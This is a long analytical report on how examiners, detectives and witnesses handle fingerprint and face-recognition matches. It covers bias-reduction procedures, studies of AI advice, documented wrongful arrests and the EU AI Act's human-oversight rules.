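Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest ratings for many kinds of information, including these:

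| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A suspect's print, compared on its own | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AFIS rankings and other search output | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings are judgements informed by earlier experiments, not measurements. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could set cut-offs and withhold anything that scores higher, but do not specify the values. A cut-off on biasing power alone would not work. If it excluded everything rated 4 or more, it would withhold both the AFIS rankings and the suspect's print, which the examiner needs for the comparison.

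LSU-E takes staff time, because one person has to screen the information and another has to run the search. Quigley-McBride and colleagues illustrate the worksheet with the Mayfield case but do not test whether it makes examiners more accurate. The FBI laboratory already applies a version of the general principle by placing greater emphasis on analysing the mark first. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this was partly a response to the Inspector General's findings on circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

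The procedure might affect juries before anyone knows how well it works. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they learned that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. That extra weight is justified only if the procedures make the testimony more reliable.

### Is delaying information enough?

Two experiments outside pattern comparison suggest that biasing information still has an effect when it arrives late. In the first, *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most with no experience of the task, assessed the risk that a fictitious sex offender would reoffend. They completed a standard risk scale, which indicated a below-average risk, and then said how far their own assessment would depart from it.

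One group saw only the facts that the scale required. A second group also saw irrelevant but damning details, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, before using the scale. A third group saw those details after using the scale but before giving their own assessment.

| When participants saw the irrelevant details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
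| After using the scale | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the details made a clear difference, but delaying them made almost none. The second experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, had a similar result with 467 people who judged whether a victim's statement was credible. Irrelevant information strongly affected their overall judgement, whether they saw it before or after scoring the individual criteria, but it did not affect those scores.

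Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information entirely rather than present it later, and pointed out that participants learned the correct risk score, which would not happen in practice. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) said that risk assessors usually cannot avoid irrelevant information, because they have much more freedom than fingerprint examiners to decide what counts as relevant. They agreed that researchers need to test the other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting changes.

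For fingerprint examiners, the most important limitation is that Oberlader and Verschuere's participants filled in the scale but did not record an overall judgement before they received the damning details. The experiment therefore tested a change in the order of information, but not LSU-E's requirement that examiners record a conclusion and justify any later change to it in writing.

Even so, Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that revealing scores after a decision would not necessarily prevent bias, though it would make the bias easier to see. A laboratory could keep examiners' conclusions from before and after they see the scores and check, for example, whether those who change an "inconclusive" to an "identification" do so mainly for candidates at rank 1.

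### Blind verification

Blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first's conclusion, is meant to prevent that conclusion from influencing the second examiner. It has some of the best evidence from working examiners. Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, studied firearms examiners in real casework. The odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high when the second examiner was blind to the first's conclusion.

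If examiners disagreed in 4% of ordinary reviews, for instance, five times the odds would mean disagreement in about 17% of blind ones, rather than 20%, because odds are not percentages. Ordinary verification would still have hidden many disagreements.

In casework, nobody knows the true answer, so the study cannot show how often the blind reviewer was right, but it shows that agreement in a non-blind review is weak evidence that a conclusion is sound. Blinding protects only the reviewer's initial judgement. Once the examiners met to discuss a disagreement, those with higher status strongly influenced the outcome.

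Blind verification requires a second full examination, and it does not remove the software's influence if both examiners see the same ranked list. Verifiers who receive only identifications, as the Dutch verifiers do, can also infer the first examiner's result. Including some exclusions would prevent this, but checking one exclusion for every identification would double the verification work.

### One candidate at a time

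People who see several faces together may pick the one that looks most like the culprit, even if the resemblance is weak. Showing one face at a time is meant to make them judge each face on its own. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this for face searches, along with a reminder that the culprit may not be on the list. They borrow both ideas from research on eyewitnesses.

That research now offers less support for showing faces one at a time. The National Policing Institute reports that 61% of law enforcement agencies use this method with eyewitnesses, but that studies have found no advantage for it and a slight advantage for showing photographs together. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2025) surveyed specialists and found them divided, though they may have favoured the one-at-a-time method in the past.

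One possible reason is that seeing faces together helps people notice what the faces have in common. If the software selected for heavy eyebrows and every candidate has them, an examiner can see that heavy eyebrows will not identify the culprit. An examiner who sees only the first candidate might take the eyebrows as evidence of a match.

Eyewitness results may not apply to examiners, because a witness relies on memory while an examiner can compare both images on the screen. But the method has another drawback for candidate lists: *Making sense of sequential lineups* (2019) found that a face's place in the sequence had a large effect on witnesses' decisions. If an agency shows ranked candidates one by one, the examiner can still infer the ranking from the order, so the agency would have to shuffle them too.

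### Adding people known to be innocent

Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding "fillers", people known to be innocent, to the candidate lists from face searches. These could be lookalikes who had died before the crime. Most people in an ordinary police line-up are fillers, so a witness who picks one has obviously made a mistake. Without fillers, everyone on a candidate list is a suspect, so whoever the examiner picks becomes a lead, and a wrong choice may never be discovered.

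Fillers would let an agency estimate its error rate in real cases. Suppose each list has 16 real candidates and four fillers, and examiners identify a filler six times in 1,000 searches. If innocent candidates and fillers are equally likely to be misidentified, those six are a fifth of all false identifications, so the total would be about 30, including 24 of real candidates. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors. Allowing for chance variation, the plausible range for the total is about 11 to 65.

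Good fillers would be hard to find. The most similar face among a few thousand dead people will usually look less like the culprit than the most similar face among 10 million living ones. Examiners would reject such fillers too easily, so the agency would underestimate its errors.

Kukucka and colleagues (2020) tested the method in *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*. They gave 43 experienced fingerprint examiners either a single suspect's print or a group of prints that included fillers. With fillers, examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers. Errors were rare, but the fillers revealed some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

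*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) reports larger experiments with 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students, nearly half of whom had no fingerprint training. Each participant made eight decisions. Some compared a mark with one suspect's print, and others with the suspect's print and three fillers, all close non-matches. Participants who picked a filler learned immediately that they were wrong.

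| Participants and method | Suspect identified, when guilty | Suspect identified, when innocent | Filler identified, when suspect guilty | Filler identified, when suspect innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, one print | 67.7% | 35.7% | – | – |
| Undergraduates, with fillers | 38.5% | 13.2% | 40.8% | 60.1% |
| Forensic science students, one print | 66.5% | 29.9% | – | – |
| Forensic science students, with fillers | 44.9% | 9.7% | 35.2% | 53.1% |

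Fillers protected innocent suspects (those who had not left the mark) but did not make participants more careful. When no print matched, undergraduates given fillers declared a match 73% of the time, about twice as often as those given one print, but most of their false matches were to fillers.

Signal detection theory gives a similar result. Counting only identifications of the suspect, the undergraduates' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.83 with either method, while their response criterion (c) rose from about −0.05 without fillers to 0.70 with them. The calculation is rough because the formulas are for yes-or-no decisions, but it suggests that fillers had much the same effect as requiring more evidence before identifying the suspect. An examiner could in principle get the same protection by being stricter, although fillers don't depend on the examiner's self-control.

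Adding fillers made an identification stronger evidence of guilt, raising the likelihood ratio from about 1.9 to 2.9 among undergraduates, but it made "no match" weaker evidence of innocence. With one print, participants answered "no match" about twice as often for innocent suspects as for guilty ones, compared with only about 1.3 times as often with fillers.

The researchers had expected the feedback to reduce overconfidence, but undergraduates' confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points with fillers and by less than one point without. The fillers made the task harder, so accuracy fell from about 65% without them to 34% with them, while the published figures imply that confidence hardly changed, going from about 66% to 62%. Eight decisions may be too few for people to learn from their mistakes, and a programming error gave the two groups slightly different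 instructions for rating confidence.

A laboratory could limit the extra work by using fillers only to verify identifications. An experiment in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (Quigley-McBride, 2020) supported this approach. In an earlier experiment, fillers had neutralised the effect of case information on novices. The laboratory would still have to decide what to do when a verifier picks a filler, because that choice proves the verifier made a mistake but leaves open whether the first examiner did too.

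### Explaining the answer, or withholding it

Explanations let people check the software's reasons as well as its answer, but studies of AI advice have found mixed results on whether this helps them catch its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI and found that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the answer easier to check.

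If that explanation is right, showing a fingerprint examiner which 12 minutiae the software paired should help, because the examiner can check each pair against the ridges. Colouring the parts of a face that most affected a score would probably help less, because the examiner still couldn't see whether the software had compared those parts correctly.

Benk and Miller compared recommendations and explanations with what they call hypothesis-driven support, which helps people explore the evidence without giving them an answer. For a fingerprint, such a tool might list which features match and which conflict for each candidate, without scoring or ranking the candidates.

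The researchers recruited 320 British adults online and kept 290 after exclusions. Each participant saw 20 sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present in each set. The sets included misleading words that seemed to fit together. For the first ten sets, participants learned whether their answers were right. The AI's help was based on answers GPT-4 had produced in advance, 70% of which were correct. The table shows how far each kind of help moved the criterion, c, compared with no help.

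| Help from the AI | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation, with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven support, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and those who also saw explanations needed the least. In both of those groups, this threshold (c) fell further between the first ten sets and the last ten. Decisions took 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

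Benk and Miller describe the lower criterion as a "hidden bias" and want designs that keep people's standards stable. It is less clear whether the change did any harm, because people were extremely cautious to begin with, with a baseline criterion (c) of 1.16. The recommendations moved them towards 0, which is the best value of c if the two kinds of error are equally bad and half the sets have a theme.

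Suppose participants had a d′ of 1.5, and an explained recommendation lowered c from 1.16 to 0.82. In 1,000 sets with a theme and 1,000 without, they would miss 131 fewer themes and wrongly report 30 more. The overall result would be worse only if a false report were more than about four times as bad as a miss.

The same shift would do more damage on a candidate list. With 19 non-mated pairs for every mated one, 131 fewer missed matches would come with about 570 more false identifications. This would do more harm than good even if a false identification were only a quarter as bad as a miss. Benk and Miller's warning is therefore more convincing for database searches than for their own puzzles, provided examiners react to recommendations in the same way.

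There is also only weak evidence that hypothesis-driven support lowers the criterion (c) less than a plain recommendation does. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, so its true effect could be as large as the −0.19 measured for a plain recommendation. The experiment does show that recommendations lowered the criterion.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the puzzles, not trained forensic examiners. These participants were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. This result does not show that they were equally susceptible, because it does not compare how far recommendations shifted the criterion in people with more and less knowledge.

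## How does a wrong lead become an arrest?

In many of the known cases, a wrong lead became an arrest after police asked a witness to confirm it. The software finds a person who looks like the culprit, an examiner agrees that the two look alike, and a witness who sees that person's photograph agrees too. All three judgments come from the same resemblance, even though the case file then seems to contain three pieces of evidence.

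Police forces warn against arresting someone on a software match alone. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) calls a match "merely a lead" and "not probable cause to arrest", in a statement published in Fox 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*. Probable cause is the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest. But the warning applies to the software's result, and each later step in the investigation produces a new result that doesn't come with that warning.

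| Step | What the next person receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A list of similar faces | The list may contain only strangers |
| Examiner's review | One name and photograph, marked as a lead | The other candidates drop out of sight |
| Detective's enquiries | A suspect with an address and perhaps a criminal record | Facts that are true of most people in the gallery look like confirmation |
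| Witness line-up | A witness's choice | The witness may be responding to the same resemblance as the software |
| Warrant application | A statement that a witness identified the suspect | The judge may not learn how the suspect came to be in the line-up |
| Arrest | A suspect who denies the crime | Officers may use the match to dismiss the denial |

### Robert Williams and the ninth candidate

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2020 how the investigation led to Robert Williams. The shop's security contractor sent the police a surveillance video, and about five months later an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched for matches to a face from it. The search covered about 49 million photographs, according to Argueta and colleagues, and returned 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, an old driving-licence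 photograph of Williams.

The examiner's report to the Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. It also described the result as only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. The police then showed the security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's, and the contractor picked him. The contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief's face only from the video.

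In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent.

The contractor only repeated the examiner's task, although the line-up looked like an eyewitness identification. Both compared Williams's licence photograph with a face from the same poor video, but the contractor did so from memory and without an examiner's training. A second opinion of this kind could catch a careless choice by the examiner, but it could not add any information about the thief beyond what the video showed.

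Williams's rank also suggests that the examiner did not simply defer to the software. The examiner chose him over eight faces that the program had ranked as more similar. The long list gave the examiner many chances to make a mistake. At the 1% error rate per face used in the earlier example, the chance of at least one false identification among 243 strangers would be about 91%.

An examiner may be able to spot some of these mistakes by checking where other photographs of the same candidate rank in the search results. If the candidate is the culprit, those photographs should also rank near the top. If they rank far down the list, the search may have found one photograph that happens to resemble the culprit. Argueta and colleagues cite research that supports this check. It works only when the gallery holds several photographs of the candidate.

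### Who chooses the candidate?

The person who picks a face from the list may have had no training in comparing faces. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that all seven law enforcement agencies it reviewed in the Justice and Homeland Security departments had started using outside face-search services without requiring staff to train in face recognition. Staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. At the FBI, 10 (5%) of the 196 people who had used one service had completed the training.

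Those searches date from 2019 to 2022, and some of the agencies have since introduced requirements. The figures cover who had been trained but not how many mistakes untrained staff made. Training may help less than hoped, since the Australian passport officers with limited training did no better than students. When the US Commission on Civil Rights later reviewed federal use of the technology, its chair, Rochelle Garza, still found "a concerning lack of federal oversight", according to FedScoop's *Civil rights commission finds 'concerning lack of federal oversight' of facial recognition*.

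New York has a more formal procedure. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, described it in a letter to the police department's inspector general. An investigating officer sends a photograph of an unknown suspect to the Facial Identification Section, which searches the department's collection of arrest and parole photographs. Staff need special approval to search any other collection. A colleague must then look at the proposed match, and a supervisor must approve it before a detective receives it.

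In November 2026, the inspector general published a report on the NYPD's use of facial recognition. The police largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology, but the inspector general found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The department said it was reviewing the report.

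CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, gives some of the numbers second-hand. The Facial Identification Section performed about 26,000 analyses in 2025. About a third of searches in a different unit, the Intelligence Division, went ahead without the required supervisor's review. The two figures cannot be used together to calculate how many searches went unreviewed, because they come from different units.

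A missing review would matter more if reviews caught many mistakes, but the published figures do not show whether they do. A review is not blind when the supervisor sees which candidate the analyst chose, and the firearms study described earlier suggests that such reviews hide many disagreements. A supervisor's signature on a New York search may therefore add little independent evidence, even when the unit follows its procedure exactly.

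### What the detective can add

A detective who receives a name can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records, bank payments or fingerprints from the scene. These checks can rule out a lookalike, because resembling the culprit does not make someone more likely to have been at the scene.

Other findings seem to confirm the lead but don't test it. Suppose a New York detective looks up a candidate and finds an earlier arrest. If the gallery contains only arrest and parole photographs, every candidate has a record, including the wrong ones. The detective has learned nothing new unless the record is unusually relevant, such as a series of crimes committed with the same distinctive method as the one under investigation. The same applies to learning that a candidate lives nearby, if most people in the gallery do.

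A record can still make the detective more suspicious, as it seemed to do for participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

The choice of photograph matters too. When Porcha Woodruff was accused of a carjacking in Detroit, the search had returned an old booking photograph of her. Argueta and colleagues report that police instead used an old driving licence photograph in the line-up, although a newer licence photograph existed. The victim picked Woodruff. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the culprit. The charges were later dropped.

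Unlike the contractor in Williams's case, Woodruff's accuser had seen the culprit in person. An eyewitness remembers things that a video does not capture, which should make the identification better evidence. But the software had selected Woodruff because she resembled the culprit. Showing the witness a different photograph of Woodruff did not remove that resemblance, and an old photograph could not show how she looked on the day of the crime.

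Woodruff sued Detroit police and lost in 2025. Officers could reasonably reply that witnesses leave things out of descriptions, so the lack of any mention of pregnancy did not prove her innocence. But the omission was a strong reason to look for other evidence before arresting her, and officers did not need to know anything about face recognition to notice it.

### Testing line-ups built from lookalikes

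Argueta and colleagues tested how well witnesses perform in line-ups when software chooses the suspect. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, each of whom judged six line-ups in a 40- to 60-minute session. The faces all came from police booking photographs of African-American men.

For each line-up, a participant first learned the face of a "culprit" by holding one photograph of him and sorting eight others into two piles, four of the culprit and four of other men. The participant could not continue until the piles were right, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, the participant saw six line-up photographs one at a time and decided whether each showed the culprit. The participant then rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

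Each line-up had six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers. In some line-ups the suspect was the culprit, shown in a photograph the participant had not seen. In the others he was an innocent lookalike, the highest-ranked wrong match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. All line-ups for a given culprit used the same five fillers, who ranked 21st to 25th in the 5,000-image gallery.

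The table shows what participants did. The numbers of line-ups are worked out from the published percentages.

| Who the suspect was | Line-ups | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence after picking someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.46 |
| Closest lookalike in 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.80 |
| Closest lookalike in 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.44 |
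| Closest lookalike in 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.18 |

When the lookalike came from the largest gallery, participants wrongly picked somebody in 62.5% of line-ups, compared with about 40% and 43% for the smaller galleries. They also picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often. The difference between the galleries of 500 and 5,000 images was tiny and could easily be chance, so the experiment shows errors jumping at the largest gallery rather than rising steadily with size.

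A fair line-up should give an innocent suspect no more than one-sixth of the wrong choices, or about 17%. In line-ups from the largest gallery, the innocent lookalike received 21 of the 65 wrong choices, or 32%. The software had searched far more faces to find him, so he looked more like the culprit than the fillers who were supposed to protect him.

A witness's choice from a line-up is weaker evidence when the innocent suspect is a lookalike chosen from a larger set of images. Participants picked the culprit in 54.9% of the line-ups that included him. They picked an innocent lookalike chosen from 500 images 8.2% of the time, so they were about 6.7 times as likely to pick the suspect when he was guilty as when he was innocent. With a lookalike from 24,000 images, this likelihood ratio fell to about 2.7.

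Suppose that, after an examiner's review, a candidate has a 30% chance of being the culprit. If a witness then picks out the candidate, a ratio of 6.7 would raise the chance to 74%, but a ratio of 2.7 would raise it only to 54%. The witness may use the same words in both cases, so a detective who ignores the search will overestimate what the line-up has added. The gallery in Williams's case was about 2,000 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, although only some of its photographs showed men who could have been mistaken for the thief.

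The confidence result is less clear than Argueta and colleagues' summary suggests. People who picked someone were more confident with the 24,000-image gallery than with the 5,000-image one, but not significantly more than with the 500-image one. The averages also combine people who picked the lookalike with people who picked a filler, and about two-thirds of the wrong choices in the largest-gallery line-ups were fillers, so we can't tell whether the lookalikes themselves inspired unusual confidence. Participants who picked someone were most confident when the culprit was present, so their confidence gave some information about accuracy.

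The experiment used only eight culprits, and just six of the lookalikes came from the 24,000-image gallery. One or two men with striking doubles could have produced much of the increase. The statistical tests also treated the line-ups as independent observations, although each participant judged six line-ups and many participants judged the same faces. The results are therefore less certain than the published probabilities suggest.

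Argueta and colleagues also ran the study in two phases, and only the second included lookalikes from the largest gallery. They replaced two of the culprits between phases, but the results for the smaller galleries combine both phases. Part of the difference between galleries could therefore come from the faces or the participants in the second phase. Comparing the three galleries within that phase alone would have been fairer.

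The participants were students who had studied several clear photographs a minute or so earlier. A real witness may have seen the culprit briefly, in bad light, and may view the line-up weeks later. Such a witness might make more mistakes, but might also be more reluctant to pick someone when an arrest could follow. Hairstyles seemed to guide many participants' choices, and some rejected photographs of the right man because his hair had changed.

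No examiner reviewed the candidates in this experiment either. Argueta and colleagues think it unlikely that an examiner would change the overall result, because the other candidates from a large gallery also look like the culprit. An examiner would probably reject some of the lookalikes who fooled participants. But the lookalikes who passed would be the ones a human finds most convincing, and police would put them in the line-up.

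Police would avoid some of these line-ups by following American Psychological Association guidelines, which advise them to put someone in a line-up only if they have evidence-based grounds to suspect that person of the crime. People dispute whether a face-search result counts as such grounds, but Indiana has now settled the question by law for its own police.

### From the line-up to the cell

A warrant application can mislead a judge even if every statement in it is accurate. An officer might write that a surveillance video shows the thief, that the suspect resembles the man in the video, and that a witness picked the suspect from six photographs. A judge would naturally treat the witness's choice as support for the resemblance. To see how little the choice adds, the judge would need to know that software had searched millions of faces for that resemblance, and whether the witness had seen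 the crime or only the video.

Police have another chance to catch the mistake when the suspect denies the crime. In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Dillon told officers that he had been more than 300 miles away. They rejected this alibi mainly because of a face-recognition match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (which calls him Richard). He was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police department and others. The complaint accuses officers of letting software "stand in for an investigation".

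That is the plaintiff's account. Police did have more than the software's result, because a witness also wrongly picked Dillon from a line-up, according to Argueta and colleagues. Officers did not have to believe his claim that he was elsewhere, since guilty people say this too. But in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames police for treating candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them independently.

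An unsupported alibi is weak evidence, but checking it can produce strong evidence. Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are even after the match and the line-up. If checking would turn up records placing the suspect far away for half of innocent suspects but only one in 100 guilty ones, finding such records would make the odds 50 to 1 against guilt. Officers who dismiss the alibi because of the match give up one of the few checks that could show the match is wrong.

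Police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an incident of public lewdness in Manhattan. A witness had picked him from a line-up, but Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, said that officers had been looking for a man of 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

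Witnesses often misjudge height, but eight inches is a large error. The height and location evidence also did not depend on Williams's face, so the resemblance that led to the software's and the witness's mistakes would not have affected it.

### What police say they gain

The NYPD calls face recognition an "important tool" and credits it with helping to close several "high-profile, violent cases", according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*. The department also uses it to identify missing people. These uses help if the software identifies someone detectives would have found later or not at all. When detectives have a clear photograph but no other leads, their alternative may be to ask the public for help, which can also produce wrong names.

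The department also says that nobody has been arrested on a face match alone. The known wrongful arrests do not necessarily contradict this, because if a witness picked the suspect from a line-up after the search, the match was not the only evidence. But the rule does not guarantee independent evidence, since a line-up can satisfy it even if the witness is responding to the same resemblance that the software found.

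Examples of solved cases do not show how large the benefit is. The NYPD reported 9,850 facial recognition requests and 2,510 "possible matches" in 2019, according to techyes' *Nypd facial recognition black lives matter activist derrick ingram*. About one request in four therefore gave detectives someone to investigate, but the figures do not include how many of these candidates were the right person.

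Even the number of correct leads would overstate the benefit. Suppose a unit issues 1,000 leads in a year, of which 700 are right, and detectives would have identified 500 of those people anyway. The searches have solved 200 extra cases. The harm from the 300 wrong leads depends on what detectives do next. If they rule out nearly all of those people with phone records or other evidence, the harm is mostly wasted time, but if they put them straight into line-ups, some will go to jail.

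Detroit might offer a useful comparison. Its police have run fewer face searches since the city tightened its rules, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That drop alone doesn't show whether the rules hindered investigations. If detectives solved as many comparable cases afterwards, the searches they gave up were probably of little use. If they solved fewer, the city could weigh that loss against the wrongful arrests it avoided.

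The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers face recognition too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is accurate, as Guariglia (2025) explains in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*. In the group's view, even a tool that never named the wrong person would give the police too much power to identify people.

### Why the known arrests do not give an error rate

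By June 2026, journalists and campaigners had linked more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States to face recognition. Legal Aid has seen seven such arrests in New York over five years. Supporters can call the risk tiny compared with the many thousands of searches, while critics can point out that most mistakes never become public. Neither can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches led to arrests and how those cases ended.

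The answer for New York depends heavily on the share of possible matches that led to an arrest, and no figure for this has been published. If the police had run 26,000 searches in each of the five years, a quarter of them had produced a possible match, as in 2019, and one possible match in ten had led to an arrest, there would have been 3,250 arrests. The one-in-ten rate is invented.

| What the seven wrongful arrests are compared with | Number over five years | Wrongful arrests |
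|---|---|---|
| Searches | 130,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Possible matches | 33,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Arrests that followed a search | 3,300 | 1 in 470 |

The last row is closest to what most people would mean by an error rate, since a search that returns nobody cannot lead to a wrongful arrest. But the count of seven includes only cases that Legal Aid has seen. Other defendants have different lawyers, and some may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence or never learn that a face search led police to them. If only one in ten wrongful arrests became known, the rate would be about 1 in 47.

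The same seven cases are therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 19,000 or 1 in 47, depending on the assumptions. The number of searches is also uncertain. In February 2025, council member Tiffany Cabán told police officials that the statistics on their website had not been updated since 2019, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). The later figure of 26,000 counts analyses, while the 2019 figure counts requests, so searches may have grown less than the difference between the two figures.

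The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Woodruff's pregnancy, Trevis Williams's height and Dillon's distance from the scene were unusually good evidence that police had the wrong person. Someone who looked like the culprit, was the right height and had spent the evening alone nearby would have found the mistake much harder to prove. Studying only the people who were cleared may make wrong matches seem easier to discover than they are.

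The missing numbers also make it hard to measure racial differences in risk. Black men have received the most attention in the known cases, according to Argueta and colleagues, but comparing groups requires the number of searches and arrests for each. The unequal false match rates described earlier are a good reason to expect unequal risks, though they don't show how large the difference is after examiners, detectives and witnesses have made their own decisions.

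A police force could start to fill the gap by recording, for every search, whether it produced a lead, whether an arrest followed, and whether evidence unrelated to the suspect's face later supported or contradicted the match. Court outcomes alone would not reliably show whether a match was correct, because prosecutors sometimes drop cases against guilty people and courts sometimes convict innocent ones. Blind tests like the Houston laboratory's would also measure how often examiners forward the wrong person as a lead, without waiting for police to arrest someone innocent.

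## What does the law require of the human decision?

In Europe and the United States, a growing number of rules forbid police from acting against someone based only on a software match. Most require a person to make the decision, and some also require other evidence. Very few require anyone to show that this person can tell a correct match from a wrong one. The most detailed rules, in the European Union's AI Act, will not apply to most police face searches until December 2027 at the earliest.

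### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act (official text on EUR-Lex) bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. They also include software that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal case.

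These categories fit some forensic tools better than others. The table gives a reading of the Act's wording, which courts have yet to test.

| Tool | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Face search from a surveillance video | Yes | It is remote biometric identification |
| Search for a crime-scene fingerprint | Arguably | Fingerprints count as biometric data and the burglar takes no active part, but "at a distance" suggests cameras |
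| DNA mixture software | Unclear | It measures how strongly evidence supports an account, which may differ from evaluating "reliability" |
| Classifier for seized files | Unclear | It may only prepare files for an examiner |
| Hash matching | Probably not | Software that follows simple fixed rules may not be an AI system at all |

A system in a listed category can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work or improves the result of a task that a person has already finished. The case for exempting face searches is weak because the software determines whom the examiner considers, although a vendor could argue that every search is preparatory since an examiner decides afterwards. The case is stronger for a program that checks an examiner's recorded opinion, as at Swofford and Champod's level 2.

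### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under a separate article, the police force or laboratory must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

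Awareness is a modest requirement because, as Wilson and Brekke argued, knowing about an unwanted influence is not enough to correct for it. A warning about automation bias might satisfy the wording of Article 14 without changing how often examiners accept a wrong candidate. The article also doesn't mention under-reliance, although an examiner who rejects correct candidates oversees the system poorly too.

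Makers must also state in their instructions how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs on particular groups of people. This duty may help more, because examiners could use those figures to interpret a score, provided the maker tested the system on images and a gallery similar to the agency's own.

For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and suggests that it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. "Separately" does not clearly mean that the second person must check without knowing the first person's answer.

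Blinding could make a large difference. In Edakoth and colleagues' test, untrained reviewers wrongly accepted 21% of the false matches at the strictest level. If two such people judged independently, both would accept about 4%. If the second always endorsed the first one's answer, the figure would stay at 21%. Independent checks also have a cost. Each of those reviewers recognised 67% of the mated pairs, so two of them would both recognise only about 45%. (Real pairs of reviewers would fall somewhere between these extremes, because the same faces tend to mislead both.)

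EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police in a country that uses this exception would still have to follow the rest of Article 14, but one person could confirm a match.

### What does "based solely" rule out?

Article 26(10) covers searches that use recorded images, such as a frame from a shop camera. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted offender need approval from a judge, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to initially identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers an ordinary search for an unknown thief.

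Whether or not they need approval, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of such a search. They must also document each use in the police file.

An arrest like Robert Williams's in Detroit might satisfy this rule. An examiner and a security contractor had both picked him, so the file contained more than the software's output.

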